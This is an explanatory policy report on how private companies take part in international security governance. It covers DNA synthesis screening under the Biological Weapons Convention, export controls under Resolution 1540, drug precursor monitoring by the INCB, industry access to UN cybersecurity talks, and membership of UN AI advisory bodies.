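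In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening by companies selling certain synthetic DNA in the EU. The proposal also covers benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make their own DNA. These machines are a problem for the voluntary system because their suppliers may never see what the owners make. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

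### The weakness that Microsoft researchers found

In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and others. Their co-authors included developers of screening software and staff of two competing DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies.

The researchers tested whether screening software would recognise AI-designed versions of harmful proteins. Some programs often failed because they relied on similarity to known sequences. The team did all this work on computers and did not make the proteins, so it could not say how many of the designs would have been dangerous.

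Wittmann and colleagues warned the software developers and US officials before telling the public, as security researchers do with software flaws. The developers improved their programs, and suppliers began using the new versions before the article came out. The updated versions caught, on average, about 97 percent of the designs that the researchers considered most likely to work. This was a large improvement, but the remaining 3 percent could matter if even one design worked, and better design tools may create new gaps.

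The researchers gave the sensitive material to IBBIS because publishing all the data might have helped someone evade screening, while withholding all of it would have kept other scientists from checking the results. IBBIS reviews requests, in which applicants must say who they are and why they need the data, and decides who may see what. Microsoft also gave IBBIS money to run the arrangement. A private foundation thus controls access to information clearly important to the BWC, with funding from a company that helped produce it.

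The researchers had no obvious alternative at the UN. They could have briefed diplomats at a side event, but a public meeting would have been a poor place to discuss a weakness that had not been fixed, and the treaty had no scientific body that could receive the findings in confidence. The proposed advisory mechanism might eventually fill that role. Under the October 2025 draft, however, all states parties would have had to agree to create a temporary group for an urgent topic, so one objection could have stopped it.

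### Is voluntary screening enough?

The companies moved much faster than the diplomats. The IGSC had a working protocol within a year, at a time when BWC members could only exchange advice, and the suppliers fixed their software while the working group was still negotiating its report. Companies could also agree on technical details without first settling old disputes about export controls. If they had waited for BWC members to agree, there might still be no common screening protocol.

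Speed matters less if customers can avoid the system. The consortium's members account for 80 percent of production capacity, and the other suppliers may screen carefully or not at all. Checking customers at every large company would do little to stop a buyer who found one careless supplier. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, in a test approved by the FBI, 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped orders related to the 1918 influenza virus that better screening should have stopped. The result suggests that a screening policy does not guarantee good screening.

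Companies that screen orders carefully also have higher costs. If a supplier receives 10,000 orders a month, its software flags 2 percent of them, and an expert spends 45 minutes on each flagged order, the reviews take 150 hours a month, or nearly one full-time job. A competitor that skips the reviews saves that salary and delivers some orders days earlier. As DNA gets cheaper, the cost of checking becomes a larger part of the price. Free software from IBBIS reduces the cost of finding matches, but someone must still examine them.

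This is the strongest argument for a legal requirement, which responsible suppliers have reason to support. A law in one large market would help, particularly if it covered imports. The American purchasing rule created an incentive similar to the trade penalty in the Chemical Weapons Convention, since companies that stayed outside the system would lose customers. But a national rule can also send buyers to countries without one. In *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, Patrick and Barton (2024) treated stronger safeguards for DNA screening and a stronger BWC as immediate priorities.

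Accountability is weak too. The BWC has no authority over the IGSC, and no treaty body can ask the consortium's members how many orders they refuse or inspect their records. The consortium can expel a member that breaks its promise, but the company may still be free to sell DNA. Article IV of the treaty requires each state party to prevent the development and production of biological weapons on its territory. Governments could strengthen accountability by agreeing that this duty includes regulating DNA suppliers, and they would not need an inspectorate to start.

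Screening could not replace inspections, because it is useful mainly against individuals and small groups that have to buy DNA from someone else. A government with a secret weapons programme could make its own DNA or order it through a respectable institute that passes customer checks.

### What BWC members have heard about AI

Since 2025, several groups have brought proposals about AI and biology to BWC members. In December 2025, INHR, a non-governmental organisation, published *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* with the support of 13 other organisations, including IBBIS, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and Johns Hopkins University's health security centre. The recommendations grew out of a dialogue among experts from the United States, China, Russia and other countries, some of whom met during BWC sessions in Geneva.

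INHR's recommendations would leave almost all the practical work to national governments. INHR wants them to involve AI and biotechnology companies in writing national rules, including rules for safety tests before a company releases a powerful general model or a specialised biological one. It also recommends that governments consider compulsory measures where competition keeps companies from adopting good safety practices voluntarily. It calls for DNA synthesis policies that cover suppliers, their customers and the makers of benchtop machines. For the BWC, it asks only that governments consider a way to give states parties expert advice on AI and other new technologies.

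Experts have also tried to explain the risks to delegates directly. UNIDIR's online briefing in February 2026, *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence*, had speakers from the EU's AI Office, the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Cambridge University, but none from a company that develops the leading models. The August briefing included OpenAI and Anthropic. Delegates there depended on the developers for much of what they heard, although one of the four speakers, Tom Inglesby, came from Johns Hopkins. Governments with their own AI testing institutes could check the companies' statements, but most BWC members have no such institute.

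The United States has put more emphasis on using AI to enforce the treaty. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead work on an AI verification system. American and German officials planned to discuss more modest uses at an August 2026 side event, starting with those available soon and leaving others until models and data had improved. Software might, for example, help an analyst compare a country's declarations with its scientific publications, but it could not make a government declare a plant or give inspectors the right to enter one.

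Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as those involving AI. DNA suppliers and AI developers could help with only some of these threats. Seed companies, animal vaccine makers and fermentation equipment manufacturers also have relevant knowledge, but they were even less visible at the 2026 meetings.

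Researchers at two universities in Hamburg are developing an AI system that addresses the drug industry's old fear of losing a valuable strain to an inspector. The system monitors an industrial process for changes in a bacterial strain's "fingerprint", which might mean that someone has replaced the strain with a harmful one. It is meant to detect the switch without revealing confidential details of the process. UNIDIR describes the work as early-stage. To find out whether the system protects secrets as well as it detects changes, the researchers would need companies willing to let them test it in working plants.

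## Companies as gatekeepers in trade: Resolution 1540 and drug precursor control

Most DNA suppliers check their customers under voluntary rules. Companies that export weapons-related goods or drug ingredients usually have legal duties too, because two UN instruments require governments to regulate this trade. Security Council Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and a 1988 UN convention covers chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Both depend on company staff to notice suspicious orders, because officials cannot examine every sale.

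### What Resolution 1540 requires

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted passing on nuclear technology. Khan's network had obtained parts through private companies in several countries. The resolution concerns "non-state actors", meaning people and groups acting without lawful authority from a government, such as terrorists and smugglers.

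Resolution 1540's main provisions bind every UN member. States may not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them, and they must pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from getting them. States must also control related materials by accounting for and guarding them, policing borders, and regulating exports, including who receives the goods.

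The passage on companies, paragraph 8(d), is weaker. It only "calls upon" states to find ways to work with industry and inform it of its obligations under these laws, and it does not give companies a say in writing them.

*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI report by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), explains that exporters' duties under national law can be demanding. A company that sells fermenters has to compare each model with a technical control list, find out who wants it and why, apply for a licence if necessary, and keep records. It may need a licence even for an unlisted item if the buyer or the intended use raises concern. Governments encourage exporters to set up internal compliance programmes for this work, and some require them.

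The Council's 15 members also sit on the 1540 Committee, which follows up on the resolution with help from a small group of experts. The committee collects national reports and connects states that need help with those that offer it. It doesn't inspect companies or track individual orders. Smith and colleagues report that, by the committee's 2022 review, 185 of 193 UN members had sent a first report and 124 had added information, but only 38 had submitted an action plan.

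A report can list a country's laws without showing whether companies follow them, and some countries are still writing theirs. UNODA's *1540er* (2025) describes a September 2025 forum in Indonesia, the third event since May to help the country develop a comprehensive export control system. In July 2026 the Gambia held a workshop on strengthening its framework, according to The Point's *Gambia strengthens national security framework through UN Resolution 1540 implementations* (2026). An exporter in a country without a comprehensive export control system may have no licensing office to consult.

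### The Wiesbaden conferences

In 2011 the Council encouraged the committee to draw on private-sector expertise, with the consent of the companies' governments. Germany and UNODA responded with the Wiesbaden Process, a series of conferences for regulators and industry. The first took place in Wiesbaden in April 2012, with money from Norway, the United States and the European Union, according to UNODA. Trade associations from several industries, including nuclear and biological, attended. Four conferences had taken place by 2015, according to a German letter to the UN Security Council (2016).

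Germany describes the later meetings in *Cooperation and Coordination between the Private Sector and the Regulators*. The 2017 conference covered customer checks, supply chains and compliance programmes. In 2019 the focus moved to banks, research and simpler licensing procedures. Regional conferences took place in South Korea, Mexico, India and Zambia. Industry representatives repeatedly asked for clearer laws and control lists that matched across countries. Participants proposed a global network where compliance staff could exchange advice with each other and with regulators. Germany recommended making this network permanent.

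The seventh global conference, in February 2023, had 82 participants, including officials from 21 countries, among them China, India and the United States. The 1540 Committee's *Information Note* describes presentations on national controls and summaries of earlier meetings, but no commitments by companies. Germany also announced a similar programme for universities, now called the Erlangen Initiative. The initiative held its third global conference in Munich in November 2025 (UNODA's *From Erlangen to Munich*) and its first regional conference for south-eastern Europe in Tirana in May 2026 (UNODA's *Erlangen Initiative Expands to Southeastern Europe*). Between these conferences, UNODA, Germany and others held a workshop in Pretoria on managing trade in dual-use goods (UNODA's *African states explore incentives, challenges and solutions*).

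There is little evidence that the conferences changed what companies do. Participants called them valuable, and Germany reports strong interest in talks by direct competitors, but neither shows whether companies later refused more bad orders or made fewer licensing mistakes. The companies that send someone to Wiesbaden probably already take export controls seriously, so the exporters most likely to miss a suspicious customer may benefit least.

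### How drug precursor control works

A precursor is a starting material for making a drug. For instance, pharmaceutical companies use pseudoephedrine in cold medicines, and illegal laboratories use it to make methamphetamine. The 1988 UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances has 191 states parties, plus the EU. It lists the precursors under international control in two tables, which contained 51 chemicals after 18 additions took effect in December 2024.

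Article 12 of the convention requires states to monitor this trade together with manufacturers, importers, exporters, wholesalers and retailers. These companies must report suspicious orders to the authorities. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of 13 independent experts in Vienna, monitors how governments carry out the convention. INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025) defines a suspicious order as one with questionable or unusual features that give reason to believe the chemical will be used to make illegal drugs.

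A government can also formally request notice of shipments before they leave the exporting country, which obliges exporting states to provide it. By November 2024, 122 governments had done so. The notice names the exporter, the importer, the chemical and the amount. Most governments send it through PEN Online, a system that INCB launched in 2006 and opens only to national authorities, so competitors cannot see each other's sales.

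In the year to 1 November 2024, exporting countries sent about 34,400 notices of planned shipments. Importing countries objected to about 2,750 of them (8 percent), up from 5 percent the year before. Most objections were administrative, and governments later released most of these shipments. The total for 2025 was similar, at more than 34,000 planned shipments (Mishra, 2026, *UN drug alert stops shipment*).

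Nobody has a reliable worldwide total for stopped shipments, meaning those that authorities withhold permanently. Only nine governments reported any for 2023 on INCB's annual form, and most of those shipments were stopped for administrative reasons. INCB also knows of suspicious shipments that were stopped but that governments did not report.

In March 2025, authorities used PEN Online to stop three tonnes of 1-boc-4-piperidone, enough to make an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl. Mishra puts this at 700 million to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses, which implies about two milligrams per dose. The chemical had come under international control only the previous December, as INCB's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) points out, and before then no treaty would have required a notice.

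A notice does not guarantee that a shipment reaches the right customer. France used PEN Online to announce a shipment of 500 kilograms of ephedrine and 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine to Libya, but INCB believes that someone diverted it inside the EU. Some notices also go unread. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) reports that importing authorities had viewed 85 percent of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since 2006, which leaves about 75,000 unopened.

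### One order, from the sales desk to an international alert

Suppose a chemical distributor receives an email order for 500 kilograms of 1-boc-4-piperidone, which can be used to make fentanyl. The buyer, a trading company with no website, offers to pay in advance and wants the drums sent to a freight forwarder's warehouse. A trained salesperson would probably ask what the buyer plans to make, but one who earns commission and doesn't know the chemical's role in fentanyl might just send an invoice.

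If the distributor refused the order without reporting it, the buyer might try another supplier, as a customer for dangerous DNA can. The duty to report is meant to prevent this. Once the distributor reports the order, its national authority can hold the shipment and ask the importing country about the buyer.

An authority that finds nothing wrong and allows the export must notify the importing country if that country has asked for notices. The importing country's officials should check that the buyer exists and has a legitimate use for the chemical, but INCB can only recommend that they read the notice and reply in time.

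If officials have reason to believe that the chemical was going to an illegal laboratory, the convention requires them to tell the countries concerned. Warning anyone else is voluntary. Officials can enter the case in INCB's incident database, PICS, which had more than 700 users in 130 countries and territories in November 2024. INCB can also send an alert to its contacts in other governments, who may then warn their own suppliers.

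If the buyer instead ordered thiodiglycol, the mustard gas precursor, the distributor might need an export licence, depending on its country's rules. The 1540 Committee would not hear about the order. The Australia Group's members tell each other about licences they refuse, but most countries do not belong to the group.

| Step | Drug precursor on the UN list | Weapons-related goods under Resolution 1540 |
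|---|---|---|
| Staff notice a bad customer | Depends on their judgement | Depends on their judgement |
| The company contacts its authority | Legal duty to report suspicious orders | Legal duty to seek a licence where national law requires one; rules on reporting suspicions vary |
| The exporting state notifies the importing state | Legal duty if the importing state has asked for notices | No general duty |
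| The importing state replies | Voluntary | No common system |
| Authorities warn other states | Legal duty towards the countries concerned, otherwise voluntary | Mostly voluntary |

Even the legal duties depend on a working national authority. By late 2024, thirteen countries had not given INCB details of an office responsible for precursors. A company there that wants to report an order might not know whom to contact.

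### Chemicals that are on no list

Traffickers can avoid most of these controls by using different chemicals. Of the 147 chemicals that authorities reported through PICS in the year to November 2024, only 18 were under international control. The others included "designer precursors", which are closely related to listed chemicals and made specifically to get around the rules.

Designer precursors and ordinary unlisted chemicals need different responses from companies. Many designer precursors have no known legitimate use, so a supplier that recognises one should be suspicious of any order for it. Ordinary chemicals such as caustic soda are much harder to control, because both illicit drug makers and many legitimate businesses use them. A supplier that reported every order would overwhelm the authorities with useless warnings.

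INCB created PEN Online Light in 2022 for voluntary notices about unlisted chemicals. By November 2024, 15 exporting governments had sent almost 1,700 notices, and importing governments had objected to about 13 percent. The total had reached 2,400 by July 2025, still far fewer than the 30,000 to 35,000 notices sent each year for listed chemicals.

Since 2009, INCB has promoted a voluntary code of practice that encourages companies to know their customers and report suspicious orders even when the law doesn't require it. INCB also keeps a surveillance list of unscheduled chemicals that illicit drug makers use, with recommended steps for industry. But INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted* describes the list as accessible only to governments, so a company has to get the information from its national authority. Secrecy may keep traffickers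 from using the list to choose chemicals, but it also makes it harder for a conscientious supplier to recognise a suspicious order. More than 100 companies in 19 sectors regularly share information on new drugs and chemicals through another INCB programme, GRIDS.

Governments can also widen the lists. Of the 18 chemicals added in December 2024, more than eight months after the vote, 16 were designer precursors. China and Canada have begun to control whole families of related chemicals, which makes it harder to escape a ban by altering one part of a molecule. In the EU, new controls on nine precursors apply from September 2026, following assessments by the EU's drugs agency in 2025 (EUDA, 2026). Traffickers can change suppliers or recipes much faster than such controls take effect.

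### What large and small companies can do

A large chemical company can employ export lawyers, buy screening software and send staff to the Wiesbaden conferences, but even one specialist is expensive for a small company. A compliance officer who costs €80,000 a year takes up 0.01 percent of revenue at a company with sales of €800 million and 2 percent at one with sales of €4 million. At a small company, the person who checks customers may also have a stake in selling to them.

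Germany said smaller companies were hard to include in the Wiesbaden Process mainly because of shortages of staff and money. It suggested reaching them through trade associations and chambers of commerce. Experts at a June 2025 workshop said that small and mid-sized technology firms often don't realise how their inventions could help someone obtain weapons (Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025)). A small supplier may have the advantage of knowing its regular customers personally, while a large manufacturer that sells through distributors may never see the final buyer.

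Companies also influence the figures that officials use to judge trade. Governments send INCB estimates of their countries' legitimate need for ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and certain other precursors, based partly on what companies tell them. The exporting country's government can then question an order that would take the importing country over its estimate. An inflated estimate makes a suspicious shipment look normal, and INCB warns governments to be careful with companies' figures. Some estimates are also more than ten years old.

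### AI tools for export compliance

AI could give small exporters some of the help that large ones already buy. According to Smith and colleagues, screening tools already use AI to compare customers with sanctions lists, known aliases, addresses and company registries. In the distributor's case, such a tool might find that the trading company shares an address with a firm under sanctions. It would be less useful for checking a new company with no history.

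Deciding whether a product is on a control list has proved harder. Smith and colleagues report that publicly available AI assistants often make mistakes when given only the law and a product description. Control lists contain layers of conditions and exceptions, and the assistants may wrongly flag a harmless item as needing a licence or miss an item that does need one. The first mistake wastes the company's time, but the second could put it in breach of the law. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they still need accurate information about the product.

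Some companies and research institutes use a more cautious design, in which an engineer answers a series of questions about the product and the software sends doubtful cases to a compliance officer. This reduces routine work and records the reasons for each decision, which helps if the licensing authority later asks about it.

Governments are trying similar tools. South Korea has used AI to help with the initial classification of nuclear goods. Australia has a public assistant that answers questions about its defence export law, but warns users that its answers may be wrong or incomplete. An authority could train a private model on past applications to identify simple exports that qualify for a general licence, leaving officials more time for difficult ones. Smith and colleagues think such a model might have to stay internal, because outsiders could feed it misleading data. They want officials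 to make the final decision in every case.

INCB began developing software in 2024 to search online markets for suspicious offers of precursors and equipment. The software may find sellers who would never report themselves and whom honest companies cannot find by checking their customers.

A shared digital ledger might help with forged paperwork by letting exporters and authorities check whether anyone had altered a certificate naming the final user of the goods. It would not show whether the original certificate was accurate. Enough companies would also have to join. The shipping company Maersk and IBM closed their TradeLens platform after too few businesses took part.

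### Can the Security Council make law for everyone?

When the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, 176 of the UN's 191 members had no vote. Critics argue that the Council exists to deal with specific threats, while this resolution required every country to write permanent laws on a general subject. Pakistan, then a Council member, raised this objection but still voted for the resolution.

Supporters of Resolution 1540 can argue that all UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council also held an open debate before the vote, and the resolution lets each state choose its own laws. The practical case is stronger still, because treaties can take years to negotiate. The chemical weapons treaty took more than a decade, and talks on an inspection protocol for the biological weapons treaty failed after ten years. A treaty would also have bound only the states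 that joined, and one country with weak controls is enough for a smuggler.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told UNODA's newsletter in 2025 that all member states appreciate Resolution 1540. Her office helps carry it out, so her statement is weak evidence on its own. Smith and colleagues offer better evidence, attributing missing reports more to a lack of staff and continuity than to political resistance. Still, a government can comply with a rule and think the Security Council had no right to impose it.

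The drug convention suggests that consent would not have solved the reporting problem. States negotiated that treaty and chose to join it, yet only 81 of the 191 parties sent INCB their 2023 data by the deadline, and only 115 had done so four months later.

The Council's shortcut put companies at a disadvantage, though. Chemical manufacturers spent years discussing the Chemical Weapons Convention with negotiators, but the first Wiesbaden conference came eight years after Resolution 1540, when many national laws were already in place. The Convention's members all apply the same schedules of chemicals, whereas the resolution has no common control list, and companies that sell across borders were still asking for matching lists at later conferences.

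## Technology companies in UN cybersecurity talks

Many technology companies have asked to join the UN's talks on how states should behave in cyberspace, and governments have turned them away. Companies own and run most of the networks involved, but a single government can keep a company out of the formal meetings, as happened to Microsoft in 2022.

### Why companies often know first

A description of a software flaw helps both the engineer who repairs it and the intruder who wants to exploit it before the repair is ready. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system. According to the *Year 8 Report* of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, more than 40 large companies joined an Anthropic project to repair important systems before attackers had similar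 tools. Intrusion tools are also dual-use, and some companies sell them as spyware.

Companies often see an attack before governments do because it happens on their systems. Microsoft (2022) told UN negotiators that it served billions of customers and had recently published two reports on cyber operations against Ukraine. It added that the victims are often companies, which hold evidence of how the intruders got in. Many specialists who respond to attacks belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which has 874 member teams in 118 countries. They work for governments, companies and universities, and warn each other during an attack, often informally.

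### From closed expert groups to an open one

The General Assembly first took up cybersecurity in 1998. From 2004 it set up six Groups of Governmental Experts, which were small and met in private, and later two working groups open to every UN member. According to *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), four of the six expert groups and both working groups agreed on reports. These reports built up a set of voluntary norms, such as protecting critical infrastructure, and confirmed that international law applies in cyberspace. Companies had no seats in the expert groups, although FIRST says some of its members took part as individuals from 2012.

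Russia proposed the more open format, which allowed outside organisations to take part. The second working group ran from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador, and immediately stalled over who could attend. In March 2022 the United States and Britain blocked its programme of work because states had not settled the rules for outside organisations, as Reaching Critical Will's *Cyber Peace & Security Monitor, Vol. 2, No. 5* reports. Delegates continued the talks informally. Russia was willing to consider copying the rules of a UN group on conventional ammunition, but Austria objected that states had agreed not to treat those rules as a precedent (Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025* (2022)).

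States approved the rules on 22 April by a silence procedure, under which a text passes if nobody objects before a deadline. Organisations with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council could attend without facing a veto. That status is meant for non-governmental organisations, so a company like Microsoft had to apply separately, and any single state could veto its application. Those admitted could attend formal meetings, speak in a dedicated session and have written comments posted on the group's website, but they could not vote or negotiate.

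### Whom governments blocked in 2022

States accepted 54 of the 86 organisations that applied and rejected the other 32. Another 17 had consultative status, which brought the total admitted to 71, according to Digital Watch's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. Russia blocked 27 organisations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Ukraine objected to a few groups based in Russia, saying they had ties to the Russian government.

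Microsoft was among those rejected, although it had opened an office in New York to work with the UN. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which then represented more than 150 companies, including Dell, Oracle and Meta, was also rejected. Microsoft complained that a disproportionate number of the rejected organisations came from industry and that most came from one UN regional group.

The rejection of FIRST was harder to explain as a dispute over corporate power. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher whose think tank was also rejected, told SC Media in *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group* that people saw incident responders as apolitical and technical. The Tech Accord pointed out that the working group would discuss how to protect incident responders from attack without hearing from them.

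Russia said in December 2022 that it decided on each request after "thorough analysis" of the organisation's activities (Russian Federation (2022)). SIPRI notes that companies were supplying computer hardware and software services during the war in Ukraine. Governments that refused to meet these firms at the UN, or could not persuade others to, were still relying on them or facing them.

### Ways round the closed door

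Companies refused accreditation could still reach diplomats. Gafoor held informal consultations, including two in July 2022, and the Tech Accord asked for them to become regular. SC Media reported that organisations without accreditation could speak only after the formal discussion, usually when many delegates had left. Microsoft kept sending papers. A company's expert could also join a national delegation, but would then speak for that government.

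Side events give participants more freedom but no part in the drafting. The Tech Accord held one on women's careers in technology that involved Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and the missions of El Salvador and the Netherlands. El Salvador's ambassador now chairs the UN's cybersecurity talks, and the Netherlands helps run one of their thematic groups. Microsoft helps fund the UNIDIR programme that produced Dominioni and Persi Paoli's study of the working group. A company with staff and money has many more ways to take part despite a veto than a small group of volunteers does, though none of this shows that a company bought influence.

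Companies have also made rules for themselves. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord began in 2018 with 34 companies, according to its *Year 7 Report*. Its members promise not to knowingly undermine online security and to oppose cyberattacks on innocent citizens and businesses. The coalition calls this "no offense" and urges states to show similar restraint. The pledge is voluntary, and no UN body checks whether members keep it.

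Other initiatives are more practical. Microsoft worked with the Canadian government and a think tank on a guide to countering election interference, and with the Czech government and the CyberPeace Institute on a guide to protecting hospitals. A health ministry can use the hospital guide whether or not diplomats in New York admitted Microsoft and the institute to the UN talks. But Microsoft warned states not to treat companies merely as a source of money and training, and it wanted to take part when governments discussed new commitments.

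### Did the companies' proposals reach the agreed texts?

Microsoft's July 2022 paper commented on a draft of the working group's first progress report, so readers can compare some of the paper's requests with what came later.

| What Microsoft asked for | What states did |
|---|---|
| Clear contacts in industry and the technical community for use in a major cyberattack | Created a directory of government contacts |
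| A steady role for outside organisations in carrying out all the group's recommendations | Promised to engage with them, but kept the single-state veto |
| Discussion of undersea cables and satellites as part of the internet's core infrastructure | Raised threats to both in July 2026 |
| Work on gaps in international law and accountability for cyberattacks | Agreed again that international law applies, but still disagreed on how |

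The clearest case is the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, which states set up to help governments reach each other during an incident. It is one of the working group's most practical results. Microsoft had argued that a separate industry directory would be worthwhile only if connected to the states' work. In December 2022 it also advised states to use FIRST's existing network for technical contacts (Microsoft). States adopted the basic idea of a directory, which was already under discussion, without the part companies had wanted to add.

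Similar wording is weak evidence that a company influenced a UN text. Microsoft asked for a "systematic, sustained, and substantive" role for outside organisations, and the working group (OEWG) used the same three adjectives in its 2022 report. But Microsoft was responding to a draft, so it may have picked up the phrase from the diplomats. Microsoft also welcomed the idea of protecting the "public core" of the internet, the systems that keep it available and reliable, but the draft had already called for this.

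Companies and the working group also moved in the same direction on spyware. The Tech Accord campaigned against "cyber mercenaries", firms that sell hacking tools and services, and the group recognised the harm this trade causes. Human rights organisations had been documenting that harm too, so the group's recognition of it cannot be credited to the companies alone.

Dominioni and Persi Paoli studied 3,210 statements by states and only partly covered outsiders' contributions. They found that states reaffirmed the existing voluntary norms but disagreed about whether to add new ones, which limited what the group could achieve. Companies seem to have helped shape the subjects discussed and the practical detail, but no agreed norm can be traced to a company's proposal. By contrast, chemical manufacturers obtained treaty provisions on confidentiality that they had asked for. Negotiators needed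 those manufacturers to open their plants to inspectors. The cyber norms involve no inspections, so a government that excludes a software company loses the company's advice but not access to a site it has to check.

### The Global Mechanism and its first plenary

In 2025 states agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which decides by consensus. It has yearly plenary sessions, thematic groups for more practical discussions, and review conferences. Under rules published by UNODA, outside organisations, including businesses, can be accredited for a five-year cycle. Accredited organisations can speak in a dedicated session, and after states in other plenary debates if there is time and the chair agrees. They must stay "apolitical", and their role is strictly consultative. The rules set no precedent for other UN processes, so they do not govern who can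 attend the Global Dialogue on AI.

States kept the veto but added a procedure for discussing it. If one government objects to a security company's application, it has to tell the chair but doesn't have to give a reason. The chair passes on any information the government provides and can spend up to three months trying to resolve the objection, then reports to the next plenary, where other states can comment. The chair still needs consensus to admit the company, so the government that objected can also block the reversal.

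The first round of applications ran from 7 to 30 April 2026, and states had until 20 May to object. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states blocked 50 of 92 applicants, or 54 percent, and that Russia alone objected to 43. Both authors work with organisations that were blocked. Official statements give the same number of Russian objections but differ on the totals. The EU (2026) wrote that states had objected to 43 of 70 applicants, while its delegate said 50 of 70 in the meeting. NAIIS (2026), a Russian information security association that was accepted, also gives a total of 70 applicants, citing the mechanism's secretariat. That total may leave out organisations with consultative status.

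The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, consulted the eight states that had objected and told the plenary on 20 July that none had changed its position, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Britain said that six of the organisations Russia had blocked had taken part in the previous working group. Microsoft and the Tech Accord signed a protest, Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). This does not show that Russia had blocked the two again, because FIRST, which had been admitted, also signed.

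Two days later, 14 accredited organisations spoke in the dedicated session, each allotted four minutes. They included FIRST and Chatham House, both excluded in 2022, and a Moscow university that trains diplomats. The only cybersecurity company was IMQ Intuity, an Italian firm that simulates attacks to find its clients' weak points. Its representative said that incidents rarely come from a single flaw and more often come from the way technology, people and suppliers depend on each other. The United Nations transcript records no speaker from a large software or cloud company.

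Governments then disagreed about whether the veto extended to the thematic groups, scheduled to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. Canada, Britain and others said these meetings were informal and therefore open to organisations that had been blocked. Britain noted that unaccredited organisations had attended a May 2024 meeting of the previous group. China, Iran and Cuba wanted the plenary rules to apply. China's delegate argued that states would not trust the results of groups that followed different procedures, and that the groups might become little more than workshops. Iran wanted even the expert speakers to come only from accredited organisations, which would let a state that blocks a company in May also keep it from briefing governments in December.

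### Should one state be able to keep a company out?

Governments that defend the veto point out that these are talks between states about national security. A company does not represent citizens, and nobody elected its managers. Equal treatment is a related concern, because a country whose largest technology firms may speak as well as its diplomats is heard more often than a country without such firms. In July 2026, the American delegate unintentionally illustrated this concern by saying that "private, Western companies" had created cyberspace. Cuba called for a "balanced focus" among outside participants.

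Some small states disagree with the veto's defenders. Kiribati said that it had no large pool of experts of its own and depended on the kinds of organisations that others had excluded. New Zealand made a similar point about its size and isolation. The United States can ask Microsoft for advice at any time, so it loses little when the company is kept out of a UN meeting, and the exclusion may widen the gap that the veto's defenders worry about. Paulus saw more room for organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America as one possible benefit of the 2022 exclusions. But the 2026 objections also affected organisations from Latin America and Asia.

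In 2026, Russia said it had blocked the organisations because they had made "unfounded political attribution" of cyberattacks or spread propaganda. Attribution, or identifying who carried out an attack, is part of security companies' work. In May 2026, for example, Microsoft published an analysis of malware that it linked to Russia. Other governments have good reason to question attributions, since some may be wrong or politically convenient. But excluding organisations for making them removes many of those with the evidence, and with them the chance to challenge that evidence in the meeting. Russia's reason is also a poor fit for some of the blocked organisations. Poland said that a law centre at the University of Łódź did no such work.

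Western governments have used the veto too. Estonia, acting for the EU, blocked the Russian security company Positive Technologies, which it said served Russia's security service, the FSB, and belonged to a group under EU sanctions. The EU argues that Russia's security services hire private companies to help with cyberattacks. Unlike Russia, Estonia objected to only one company and published detailed reasons. Many governments want some way to refuse a company because a firm close to an intelligence service may not be a neutral adviser. The same concern could apply to American firms with intelligence contracts.

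Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that companies and researchers need to be present while states are still drafting, because comments on a finished text change little. They also want objecting states to give reasons that others can test. That would make the veto more embarrassing to use, but a determined government could give a poor reason and keep its objection. Letting a large majority of states overrule an objection would be more effective. But the Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so the states that use the veto most would have to agree to that change.

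## Companies in the UN's civilian AI bodies

Technology companies have found it much easier to join the UN's civilian work on AI than its cybersecurity talks. A Google executive co-chaired the group that proposed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and at least eight of the Panel's 40 members hold positions at companies. But neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can require an AI developer to hand over information or change a product.

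### The High-Level Advisory Body

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of 39 experts who served as individuals. He chose them after an open call for nominations, and governments had no vote on the list. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, co-chaired the group with Carme Artigas, who then ran AI policy in the Spanish government. Other members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

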